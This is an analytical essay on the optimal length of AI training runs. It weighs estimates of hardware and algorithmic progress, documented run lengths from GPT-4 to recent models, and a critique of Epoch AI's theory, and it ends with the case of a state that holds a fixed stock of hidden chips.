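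Even changing a network's design does not always require training from scratch. DeepSeek took an existing model and replaced its attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones, with a version that uses only some of those earlier tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the conversion took about 946 billion tokens of further training. The converted model performed about as well as its predecessor and cost much less to run on long texts. This is limited evidence against Gwern's view, because DeepSeek wanted to lower running costs and did not test whether a model trained with the new design from the start would have been better.

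Experiments with small models suggest that reuse brings diminishing returns. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, carried out more than 450 training runs in two stages. In the second stage they either trained the model on a new subject, such as code or mathematics, or enlarged it and continued with the same kind of data. They found that the final error follows

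error = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

where D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of tokens in the two stages, and the other symbols are positive constants. A larger D₁ gives the second stage a better starting point but also weakens the effect of each further token. When they doubled a model of half a billion parameters to one billion, the enlarged model was ahead of a new one after a small amount of further training, but with enough tokens the new model overtook it.

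These models had at most about a billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. The formula also predicts that a starting model with less training will eventually overtake one with more, but Liew and Kato could not confirm this because random variation hid any difference. A reused model can also lose some of what it had learned when it is trained on new material. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats this forgetting as the main risk of continued training, but considers continued training more practical than restarting for updating a model's knowledge. The common remedy is to mix some of the old data with the new.

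Some teams still throw away partly trained models. *No Second Run* (2026) describes how SII and Xinxu AI built a model with 30 billion parameters in three months. They stopped one pilot run after one trillion tokens and another after three trillion, each time revising the data, code and settings before starting again. At one trillion tokens, the average score on 22 tests was 47.8 for the first pilot, 52.0 for the second and 56.8 for the main run. By then, the main run had already passed the second pilot's score at three trillion tokens.

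The pilots used about a quarter of all the tokens the team trained on, which was modest for a threefold saving. The team lost little by restarting because it did so early. It also kept correcting faults during the main run, so even that run did not use a single method throughout.

OpenAI appears to have combined the two approaches. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was the company's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. GPT-4.5 came out fourteen months earlier, and OpenAI released GPT-5 and four successors in between. If that is right, the company improved existing models for about a year and then started again. The interval between new base models includes research and other training, so it doesn't measure the length of a single run.

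### Run length when a model is never finished

In a chain of models such as Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2, it makes more sense to count each stage as a separate run than to count the whole chain as one. The formula for the best run length includes a penalty for being unable to change chips or methods, and each stage was an opportunity to change both. Each run therefore starts when the developer last chose its chips and method. Any part the developer can't replace, such as the basic shape of the network, still dates from an earlier stage and falls further behind newer designs.

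Compute still adds up across stages, so five nine-month stages put almost four years of computation into one set of weights, even though no stage runs longer than about the optimal length. This matters for a state with a fixed stock of hidden chips.

How much the earlier computation is worth depends on what the next stage is for. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) gives one way to estimate this: measure how well the old model already predicts the new data, then convert the result into an equivalent amount of compute. The paper applies this method to a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule took about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. For the new data, that training was equivalent to only 7.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a quarter of one per cent. This figure is used to choose settings for further training on one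 particular collection of data and does not measure the model's general ability. The total FLOP of all stages is therefore an upper estimate of how much a long chain has achieved.

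## How fast chips and algorithms are improving

The length of the longest worthwhile run is one divided by the sum of the growth rates for chips and training methods. Estimates of the growth rate for chips agree closely. Estimates for training methods range from about 1.3x to 60x a year, which would put that length anywhere from 21 months to under 3 months.

### Chips

Analysts measure hardware progress by dividing each chip's peak speed by its price and fitting an exponential trend to the results by release date. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues used a doubling time of 2.46 years, which is equivalent to 1.33x a year. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, from its database of machine-learning chips, is 1.35x a year, with a range of 1.25x to 1.47x. In February 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cited an Epoch figure of 1.3x a year.

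These differences hardly affect the limit. If methods improve 3x a year, the limit is 9.1 months at the slow end of Epoch's range for chips and 8.1 months at the fast end.

The trend in peak 16-bit speed per dollar probably misses some of the benefit of newer chips, because manufacturers have adapted them to transformers and to numbers with fewer bits.

### Image recognition and language models

The 2022 calculation took its rate of algorithmic improvement from image recognition. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown rebuilt popular open-source image classifiers and counted the computation each needed to match AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen by a factor of 44, or about 1.72 per year. A 2022 study fitted a statistical model to image-recognition results and found that the requirement halved every nine months, a faster rate equal to a factor of 2.5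 per year.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the statistical approach to text. They collected results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers, and 231 of the models had enough information to use. The measure of performance was how well each model predicted the next token in one of three standard text collections. The analysis starts from a scaling law, a formula that relates prediction error to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

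error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The other symbols are constants. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective amounts that grow exponentially with the year of publication, so that a newer model performs like an older one with more parameters and more data. They then found the growth rates that best fitted the results. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

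They tested about 90 versions of this model. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given error halves every 6.1 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Pooling the estimates from different versions gives 7.5 months. (A chart in the paper swaps the labels on these two medians.) The main estimate is a halving time of about 8 months, or 2.8x a year, with an interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. A halving time of 2 months would put the limit on run length at 2.7 months, and one of 22 months would put it at almost 18 months.

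Ho and colleagues had doubts about their result. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a total gain of about 22,000x, but they did not observe a gain of even 10,000x anywhere in their data. They also tried versions of their model in which α and β change over time, which would make the gain from new methods depend on the size of the run. Those versions fitted almost as well, so they could not tell from the data whether the gain is the same at every scale.

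Another weakness is the assumption that every developer has equally good methods on a given date. In Epoch AI's 2026 newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the paper's first author, accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

### From 15 months to 8.6

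In its 2025 update, Epoch AI estimated algorithmic progress at 3x a year, with a range of 2x to 6x. Updating only the 2022 estimate for chips would have shortened the longest worthwhile run from 14.6 months to 14.3. Updating only the estimate for algorithms would have shortened it to 8.7 months, and updating both shortens it to 8.6. Almost all of the drop therefore comes from measuring progress in language models instead of image classifiers, and is not evidence that progress accelerated between 2022 and 2025.

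Epoch also included the uncertainty in both rates in its calculation, which gave a 90 per cent interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If chips improve at 1.35x a year, 6.1 months corresponds to algorithmic progress of 5.3x a year, and 14.2 months to 1.7x. The old rate from image recognition is at the slow end of this new range.

The table gives the limit for other rates of algorithmic progress, assuming chips improve 1.35x a year. The last column compares a one-year run with the best run for the same budget and end date.

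| Algorithmic progress | Growth rate g_S | Best run length | Effective compute of a one-year run, as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x a year | 0.41 | 17 months | 95% |
| 2x a year | 0.69 | 12 months | 100% |
| 3x a year | 1.10 | 8.6 months | 94% |
| 6x a year | 1.79 | 5.7 months | 70% |
| 10x a year | 2.30 | 4.6 months | 52% |

Slower progress would lengthen the limit by more months than faster progress would shorten it. If the true rate is 1.5x rather than 3x, the limit doubles, whereas a rate of 10x shortens it by only four months.

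### Estimates of 10x a year and more

In his newsletter, Ho now guesses that algorithmic progress is around 10x a year, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between 2x and 50x. Those two rates would limit a worthwhile training run to 12 months and 2.8 months respectively. The guess includes progress in post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or to reason, which the 2024 paper left out.

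Some of the highest estimates come from a simpler method, which picks a level of capability and tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach it. Aaron Scher used this method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) and found a rate of 16x to 60x a year for models released between 2023 and 2025. Usually only a few models are near any given level, so the results can be absurd. In Ho's example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

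A comparison over a longer period gives a more moderate result. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. According to Ho, this implies progress of 2x to 5x a year.

Ho himself finds an efficiency gain of 10x a year hard to explain. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it should have been about a million times as efficient. Yet the two models have broadly similar designs. He thinks better data explains part of the gain, and that some methods look more efficient as training runs grow.

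### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions produced the 22,000x gain. They took a small modern transformer, replaced individual components with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference each. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains together gives a predicted improvement of 21.7x over an LSTM, the leading language model design before the transformer, but the measured improvement was 7.9x.

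The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The gap between old-style and modern transformers stayed about the same across scales.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from LSTMs to transformers made training 352 times more efficient, when extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 (about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP). Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between larger models and more data, contributed another 3.7x, and everything else they counted contributed 2.6x. Together these gains multiply to about 3,360x. The first two, which depend on the amount of compute, account for 88 per cent of the total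 on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues convert the total to 2.1x a year, which would limit worthwhile training runs to 11.5 months.

Even that rate may overstate the reward for waiting. Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer who uses the same mixture-of-experts transformer (a design that activates only part of the network for each token) every year, but trains it with more compute each time. The model's advantage over an LSTM grows by 63 per cent a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at 2x. Setting g_S to 63 per cent gives a longest worthwhile run of 15 months. But the developer's method is not improving, so g_S should be zero, which raises the limit to 40 months, based on improvements in chips alone.

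There are good reasons to doubt the exact figures. Ho points out that the experiments used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, so conclusions about runs of 10²³ FLOP require extrapolating very far. The study did not test changes in data, and it ends in 2023. Ho also notes that models improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, so an advantage that comes with scale cannot explain that improvement.

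*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation for the same result, that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. If compute had stayed fixed, they might have found methods that worked better at a fixed size. In that case, the historical record would be weak evidence of how fast such methods could improve.

### Five kinds of progress

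Steven Byrnes, the writer of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, used the Gundlach results to argue that the usual exponential rates mix together very different things. Suppose that the transformer beats the LSTM by ten times as much at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018. If developers had switched in 2018 and then changed nothing except the size of their runs, Ho's method would still record a further gain of 10x over seven years, or 39 per cent a year. (Byrnes rounds this to 50 per cent.)

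Byrnes divides algorithmic progress into five kinds. Improvements to the core learning method since the transformer come to perhaps 10x from 2018 to early 2026, or about 30 per cent a year. Techniques that let models handle longer texts are also important, but he could not quantify their effect. Engineers keep tuning software to particular chips, but the gains are limited because utilisation cannot exceed 100 per cent. Better data matters a great deal for benchmark results. The last group includes reasoning and training on human feedback, which he does not think can be expressed as efficiency.

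Byrnes also rejects an estimate of 4x a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, because over seven years it would amount to 16,000x. He suspects that the estimate counts some gains twice. If a larger cluster cuts utilisation from 60 per cent to 40 and engineers then restore it to 60, a company may record a gain of 1.5x. But a count of the extra chips that assumed 60 per cent utilisation would already include that gain. One reader replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, and that progress may have been slower in earlier years.

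Several other commenters thought Byrnes's first estimate for core methods, 3–5x, was too low. One commenter listed techniques used in DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's weights, which they thought was worth about 2x by itself. A researcher on the Gundlach paper replied that these techniques matter but fall outside the period it covers. Byrnes accepted some of the suggestions and raised his estimate to 10x in the second version of the essay.

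The same critic pointed to Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model that matched the score of two public models from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes thought better data could explain this, since DeepMind had about twenty times as much text from books. Either way, the comparison supports Whitfill's objection, because a developer with good data or private methods can be years ahead of others.

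Another commenter defended the 2024 estimate, arguing that the dataset includes models of many sizes from many dates after 2018, so the effects of time and compute can in principle be separated statistically. The commenter conceded that time and compute are so closely correlated that the results are very noisy.

### Which gains reward waiting

A developer benefits from delaying a training run only if waiting brings improvements that come with time rather than with more compute, and that it could not add to a run already under way. The table shows which of the main kinds of improvement meet both conditions.

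| Kind of gain | Does it reward a later start? |
|---|---|
| Better network designs and learning rules | Yes, unless a half-trained model can adopt them |
| An existing method's growing advantage at larger scale | No, because the developer can get it at any date by using more compute |
| Software tuned to particular chips | Little, because engineers can improve it during the run |
| Better training data | Partly, because the developer can switch data during the run but has already spent compute on the old data |
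| Better post-training | Little, because it comes at the end and can use the latest methods anyway |
| Learning from a stronger model's output | Only for developers behind the leaders |

The last of these, called distillation, can save a lot of compute. Ho cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of the capability of the larger BERT for about 3 per cent of its training compute. Distillation also helps explain why estimates of catch-up progress are so high. Developers trying to build the best model have no stronger model to learn from, so Scher's 60x a year does not apply to them.

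Data may be the most important item in the table and is the hardest to measure. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better data explains most of the improvement, and notes that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around a billion dollars. But Ho and colleagues measured prediction error on fixed collections of text, and better training data reduces that error only slightly. Their estimate may therefore include gains from scale that a developer would not get by waiting, and leave out gains from data that it would partly get by waiting.

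Byrnes compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a small open-source model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later, a fall of about 600x. Byrnes roughly breaks this down into 6x from cheaper chips, 5x from core methods, 2.5x from tuning software and 8x from data.

If waiting brought gains from all of these, the best run length would be 13 months. Leaving out software tuning raises it to 15 months, and leaving out data as well raises it to 25. These figures are for one very small model, and Byrnes did not check the breakdown in detail. Still, they suggest that a limit of 8.6 months may be too short for a developer who can update data and software during the run. Nobody seems to have measured how much better a run of fixed size becomes when it starts later, which is the rate the formula needs.

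### Faster progress at Anthropic

Estimates based on older models may also miss a recent acceleration. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewing staff and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

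The main evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. A reader's analysis, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), treats Anthropic's first Mythos model as a one-off jump and finds that the trend is 1.63 times as steep after it as before.

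Part of the acceleration may be limited to certain kinds of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, but one of its four measures showed no acceleration. On that measure, models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions.

METR's result cannot simply replace g_S in the formula for run length. Each extra point on an index of this kind corresponds very roughly to a fixed multiple of effective compute, so a doubling in the index's growth is not the same as a doubling from 3x a year to 6x. The slope also reflects the growth of training compute plus the growth of efficiency, and only efficiency growth belongs in g_S.

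Suppose that training compute was growing at 4.1x a year, the trend for notable models that Gundlach and colleagues cite, and methods were improving at 3x. As continuous rates these are 1.41 and 1.10, or 2.51 together. If the total doubles to 5.02 while compute growth stays the same, methods must account for the remaining 3.61, which is 37x a year, and the best run length is 3.1 months. If training compute was not growing, doubling the slope doubles g_S, the rate for methods, to 2.20, or 9x a year, and the best run length is 4.8 months. With compute growing at 4.1x and methods improving at 1.4x, the figure for all developers, the same doubling gives a best run length of 5.0 months.

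*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That makes it more likely that better methods did, but it does not show how fast methods are improving. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic had them removed from the published assessment. Benchmark scores also depend on post-training and on how much computation a model uses when answering, both of which a developer can choose after the run starts.

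METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI doing research work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more compute for experiments. If compute for experiments is that important, a long training run has another drawback, because it occupies chips that could be used to find better methods for the next run.

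A developer gains from waiting for better methods only if it can obtain them. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that leading companies may keep algorithms and data to themselves, so progress could slow substantially for everyone else even as it speeds up for them. Faster progress in methods would shorten the longest worthwhile run for Anthropic, but the limit could stay near 8.6 months or even lengthen for a developer that has to rely on published research.

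## How long real training runs last

The largest training runs of known length took about three months, roughly a third of the 8.6-month limit. But runs have been getting longer, and if the trend continues, those for leading language models will reach the limit in 2027.

### The trend towards longer runs

AlexNet trained for five and a half days in 2012, GPT-3 for 15 days in 2020 and GPT-4 for 95 days, according to Epoch AI's list of about 185 training runs. The list covers notable models published since 2010, meaning those that were expensive, influential, widely used or the best of their time. It leaves out fine-tuned versions of existing models. Across the list, run length grew by 1.2x a year.

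Run length grew faster among leading language models, at 1.4x a year. Epoch AI calculated this rate from the 38 language models released since 2020 that had an estimated run length and were among the five largest models by compute when they came out. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of run length against publication date. Refitting the line to many random resamples of the 38 models gave a 90 per cent interval of 1.3x to 1.5x.

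At that rate, run length reaches the limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. To find the interval, Epoch repeatedly picked one of the refitted trends and one plausible value of the limit at random, and calculated when the two would meet. Uncertainty about the limit explains much of the interval's width. Even if run length grows at exactly 1.4x a year, it would reach a limit of 6.1 months around May 2026 and a limit of 14.2 months around November 2028.

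These are publication dates. Sevilla told Filan that Epoch uses them because it often does not know when training began. A model released in May 2027 after 8.6 months of training would have started training around August 2026 or earlier.

Longer runs have been an important source of growth in compute. Epoch AI fitted separate trends to three terms of the compute formula for leading models since 2018. The number of chips grew by 1.69x a year, run length by 1.53x and the speed of the hardware by 1.41x. On a logarithmic scale, the share that came from run length is

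ln 1.53 / (ln 1.69 + ln 1.53 + ln 1.41) = 33 per cent

Utilisation, the fourth term, seemed to grow about 1.1x a year, but Epoch had figures for only 22 models and left it out. If run length stopped growing, developers would have to use 2.6x more chips each year, instead of 1.7x, to keep compute growing at the same rate. Epoch suggests they could build clusters more quickly or spread a run over several sites.

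### Three months at the top

Among the very largest runs, the growth in length may already have stopped. Epoch's list contains six models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Model | Published | Compute (FLOP) | Run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 days |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 104 days |
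| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 92 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 days |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 days |

Grok-3 used almost 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 but trained for five days less. The 1.4x trend depends heavily on earlier models, such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM (64 days in 2022). Traced back from the crossing in May 2027, the trend implies a run of about 64 days at GPT-4's publication date and about 122 days at Grok-3's. GPT-4 trained for much longer than the trend implies, and Grok-3 for much less time.

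Six runs are too few to show that growth in run length has stopped, and some of the lengths are estimates. Sevilla told Filan that Epoch began its estimate of Gemini Ultra's compute by guessing how many chips Google had and how long the training had lasted. A second estimate, based on benchmark scores, was similar, but he thought the result could still be off by a factor of five.

If the largest runs start to lengthen again, when they reach the limit depends heavily on the starting point. Starting from Grok-3's 90 days, they would reach it in spring 2028 if their length grew 1.4x a year, but not until the end of 2030 if it grew 1.2x a year.

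Only two runs in the list lasted longer than 8.6 months. DreamerV3, a 2023 system that learned to play games, took 272 days. It used so little compute that a single A100 at 40 per cent utilisation could have done the work in three weeks, so it is no guide to large runs. OpenAI Five took 296 days. Berner and colleagues explain that it trained for only 180 of those days, and that the project took ten months because the team sometimes restarted or went back to an earlier version. The longest run for a language model also took 180 days. It produced Falcon-180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2023.

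### Runs from 2025 and 2026

EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter language model from the Korean company LG, had the longest documented run of these two years. It lasted 133 days but used less than a hundredth of Grok-3's compute. Most other developers that have published a figure trained for less than two months.

The American company Arcee trained its Trinity Large model on 17 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips, according to Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview*. Pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, took 33 days. Arcee's Lucas Atkins told VentureBeat that the previous generation of chips would have needed two to three months, by which time a new generation of models would have been out. He expected a slow run to produce an outdated model, which resembles the reasoning behind the limit. But he was explaining the benefit of fast chips, and did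 not say that Arcee had timed its start to get them.

Microsoft AI (2026) trained its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch. The company reported that failures and slowdowns took up 51 hours of pretraining, and that 90 per cent of the total time was useful. From these figures, the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood inferred that pretraining took 510 hours, or 21 days, on about 8,000 chips.

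| Model | Released | Run length | Stages included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 90 days | All, by Epoch's definition |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 2025 | 133 days | All, by Epoch's definition |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 2025 | 56 days | All |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 2025 | 77 days | All, with 21 more days of reinforcement learning |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 33 days | Pretraining only |
| EngGPT2 | 2026 | About 41 days | All, if each stage followed the last |
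| MAI-Base-1 (basis of MAI-Thinking-1) | 2026 | 21 days | Pretraining only |

The stages matter because developers now do much of their work after pretraining, especially in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and a program rewards successful attempts. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an unusually clear breakdown. Pretraining took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 H100s. Post-training took another nine days, including several trial runs to find good settings. After releasing the model, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for 21 more days on 224 chips and published the result as Olmo 3.1.

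Those 21 days lengthened training by 38 per cent but added only about 8 per cent to the chip-hours. The pattern was the same for EngGPT2, a much smaller model. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), the main phase ran for 23 days on up to 512 chips, and 17 of the remaining 18 or so days used 64 chips or fewer. A long period of reinforcement learning can therefore make a run look much longer while adding few chip-hours, and the owner can use the free chips to start the next model.

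### What developers no longer publish

Epoch AI defines training time as the time elapsed during all stages of training, including reinforcement learning. If a developer starts from an already public model, the time spent training that model does not count. Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 are therefore separate runs, and their training times are not added together.

Some of Epoch's entries seem to cover only pretraining. Its worked example, Llama 2 70B, is listed at 1,728 hours on 1,000 chips. According to the entry's notes, pretraining took 1,720,320 chip-hours, or about 1,720 hours on 1,000 chips, which leaves almost no time for anything else. The omission hardly matters for models from 2023, because their post-training was short, but it could leave out weeks or months of training for recent reasoning models.

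A larger problem is that most developers don't disclose how long training took. Epoch has a training time for 558 of the 3,731 models in its database, or 15 per cent. Its list of notable runs contains 28 from 2023, ten from 2024 and three from 2025. Some of this decline may be due to delays in collecting data, but Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, reports that several of the largest systems, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are now released without a training duration.

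Developers that release their weights often disclose little more about training time than those that don't. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documents for 41 open models against the criteria of a published transparency index. Only two models' documents adequately reported how long development took, and only two adequately reported the compute used in the final training run. The criteria are strict, and some reports that gave chip-hours fell short because they lacked enough detail about the method or the stage of training. Even with chip-hours, a reader can't calculate the length of a run without knowing how many chips ran at once.

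The models with missing figures therefore matter most for the limit. A leading laboratory could have trained a model for seven months in 2026 without outsiders being able to tell.

### A test on 95 past runs

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, by the student who wrote the 2023 critique of Epoch's theory, tested the theory against past runs. It began with 746 runs from Epoch's datasets, but most had no recorded length, and removing incomplete entries left 95. The student looked up the price of each type of chip and recalculated compute from run length and peak speed, assuming 30 per cent utilisation for every run. The student left Google's TPU chips out of the cost comparisons because Google rents them rather than selling them.

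The student first checked whether any run had exceeded the theory's limits at the time. These were 42.6 months if only chips improve, 10.0 months if chips and methods improve, 9.1 months if chips improve and budgets grow, and 5.4 months if all three happen. The longest run in the sample had taken 4,320 hours, or about six months, so it exceeded only the shortest limit.

That run dates from 2019 and appears to be OpenAI Five, which trained for 180 days, or exactly 4,320 hours. Counted from its first day to its last, the run took 9.7 months, which would also exceed the 9.1-month limit. But both limits assume that a developer cannot add chips or change methods during the run, and OpenAI changed its system about every two weeks. Exceeding the 5.4-month limit by half a month also loses little, since the formula for runs of the wrong length gives a six-month run over 99 per cent of the effective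 compute of a 5.4-month run. This single case is therefore weak evidence against even the shortest limit.

The student then asked whether developers choose run lengths as the theory describes. If they delay to get better chips, they should train on recent ones. But the average run used a chip that had been on the market for 2.54 years, which roughly halved the speed the developer got per dollar. The average age was about the same for runs of more than 100 hours, at 2.53 years, and higher for runs above 10²⁰ FLOP, at three years.

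The essay's best evidence is that some developers use chips that are two or three years old, so they are not timing their runs to catch the newest ones. The cost of using old chips is less certain, because the student relied on list prices for many of them. A developer may have bought its chips at a discount, or already owned them and had nothing to gain by waiting.

The theory also implies that developers who start early accept worse chips in exchange for a longer run. The student compared runs from the same year and found this trade-off only in 2016, which had just four runs. Its absence in other years is weak evidence against the theory, because the trade-off applies to one developer choosing a start date for one deadline, whereas the sample mixes companies and universities with very different budgets and aims. Chip makers also release a new generation only every year or two, so developers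 who trained in the same year mostly had the same chips to choose from.

The third comparison is no evidence either way. The student found that longer runs delivered much more compute per dollar, with R² values of about 0.85, which means that run length accounted for some 85 per cent of the variation. The essay concludes that developers could have got more for their money by training longer, and so were not trying to maximise compute per dollar. But the student calculated compute per dollar as

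speed per dollar × utilisation × run length

with utilisation fixed at 30 per cent. If two developers use the same chips and one trains for ten times as long, that developer gets ten times as much compute per dollar by definition. The correlation would appear even if developers drew their run lengths out of a hat. The essay concedes that the result is unsurprising for this reason, yet still counts it against the theory. That most developers could have gained by training longer is also what the theory predicts for any run shorter than the limit.

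The dataset had no measure of better training methods, so the test did not cover them. Better methods account for almost four-fifths of the growth rate that sets the limit, according to Epoch's 2025 estimates. A developer might ignore chip release dates and still postpone a run until its researchers had finished testing a new design.

The student was more than 95 per cent confident that the theory does not describe how developers chose run lengths in the past, and 85 per cent confident that it will not in future. The evidence on old chips supports the first judgement reasonably well. The student still considers the calculated limits plausible and offers a rough alternative of six months, the length of the longest run in the sample. Extending the trend in each year's longest run gives a similar figure of 6.6 months for 2030. The student acknowledges that this trend may be an artefact, because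 the sample contains more runs from later years and a larger group is likely to include a longer maximum.

### What developers say about their choices

The student also wrote to many AI researchers asking how they decide on a run length. Many did not reply, and many of those who did said they could not discuss it. The most detailed answers came from the Discord server of EleutherAI, a group that trains and publishes open models.

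Members there said that they and other researchers they knew of generally don't plan around future chips or methods, because progress comes in large jumps that are too hard to forecast. They also said that unexpected advances can lengthen a run if a developer decides to adopt them partway through. Their examples were training on human feedback and Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to judge its own answers by a set of written principles. According to them, OpenAI also lengthened GPT-4's training by changing hardware mid-run.

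The claim about GPT-4 is second-hand, and EleutherAI worked on a much smaller scale than the leading companies. Its GPT-NeoX-20B trained for 90 days, about as long as GPT-4, with less than a two-hundredth of the compute. The testimony is still useful because it is consistent with the evidence on old chips. It also suggests that unforeseen progress can prolong a run, whereas in the theory, developers anticipate progress and start later.

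Sevilla, who wrote Epoch's reply under the essay, accepted that the timing of releases drives these decisions but still expected a ceiling of about a year. In his newer data, the run lengths of notable models had grown by around 30 per cent a year over the past decade. Starting from recent large runs of about 90 days, he estimated that run length would triple to nine months by the end of the decade. That is two or three years later than the central date from the 38 leading language models, mainly because his estimate starts from a shorter run.

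In his interview with Filan, Sevilla mentioned that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said developers should increase the size of their runs gradually, because a long run can go badly wrong and waste everything spent on it. This risk is a reason to avoid long runs even if chips and methods never improve.

### Evidence about a limit that few have reached

Developers who want an early release, or who fear a failed run, will stop after three months whether the longest worthwhile run is nine months or three years. The many short runs on record are therefore compatible with almost any upper limit. But they are evidence against using 1/g to predict how long a run will last. Three months of training yields only about two-thirds of the maximum effective compute. The leading companies would probably not have accepted that loss if they couldn't reuse their chips for the next model.

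Existing runs are also consistent with a much lower limit. Some estimates of algorithmic progress imply a limit of 2.8 months, and the six largest runs all lasted slightly longer than that. But effective compute changes little near the best run length, so even the longest of the six, Mistral Large, would have lost only about 2 per cent of it by running too long.

A run much longer than the limit would be more informative. If a developer with an ordinary budget trained for two years without changing its chips or methods and still produced a leading model, then either the limit would be wrong or progress would be much slower than Epoch estimates. There is no record of anyone trying this. OpenAI Five comes closest, but OpenAI kept changing its methods during the run.

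If training runs kept getting longer, but more slowly as they approached nine months, that would be some evidence that the limit affects developers' decisions, although fear of releasing models late could have the same effect. The limit does not explain why the largest runs stayed at about three months from 2023 to 2025. Only the companies know whether runs have lengthened since then.

All of these developers could buy or rent newer chips for their next model, so the length of their training runs is poor evidence of how long a developer would train if it had to keep the chips it already owned.

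## A programme that cannot replace its chips

A state that hides chips from inspectors may be unable to buy more later. This seems to imply that its training runs should be shorter than an open developer's. Using their 2022 growth rates, Sevilla and colleagues found that the best run length is 10.2 months for a developer who can add new chips during training and 6.5 months for one who cannot. They also list broken hardware among the reasons for shorter runs.

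The 6.5-month figure assumes that the developer could afford more chips if it waited. A programme with a fixed stock has less reason to wait than an open developer, so its best run is longer. Chip failures shorten this run, but probably not by much.

### Collecting chips before a run

The gap between 6.5 and 10.2 months arises because a developer who cannot add chips has to start later to use a budget that grows 2.8-fold a year.

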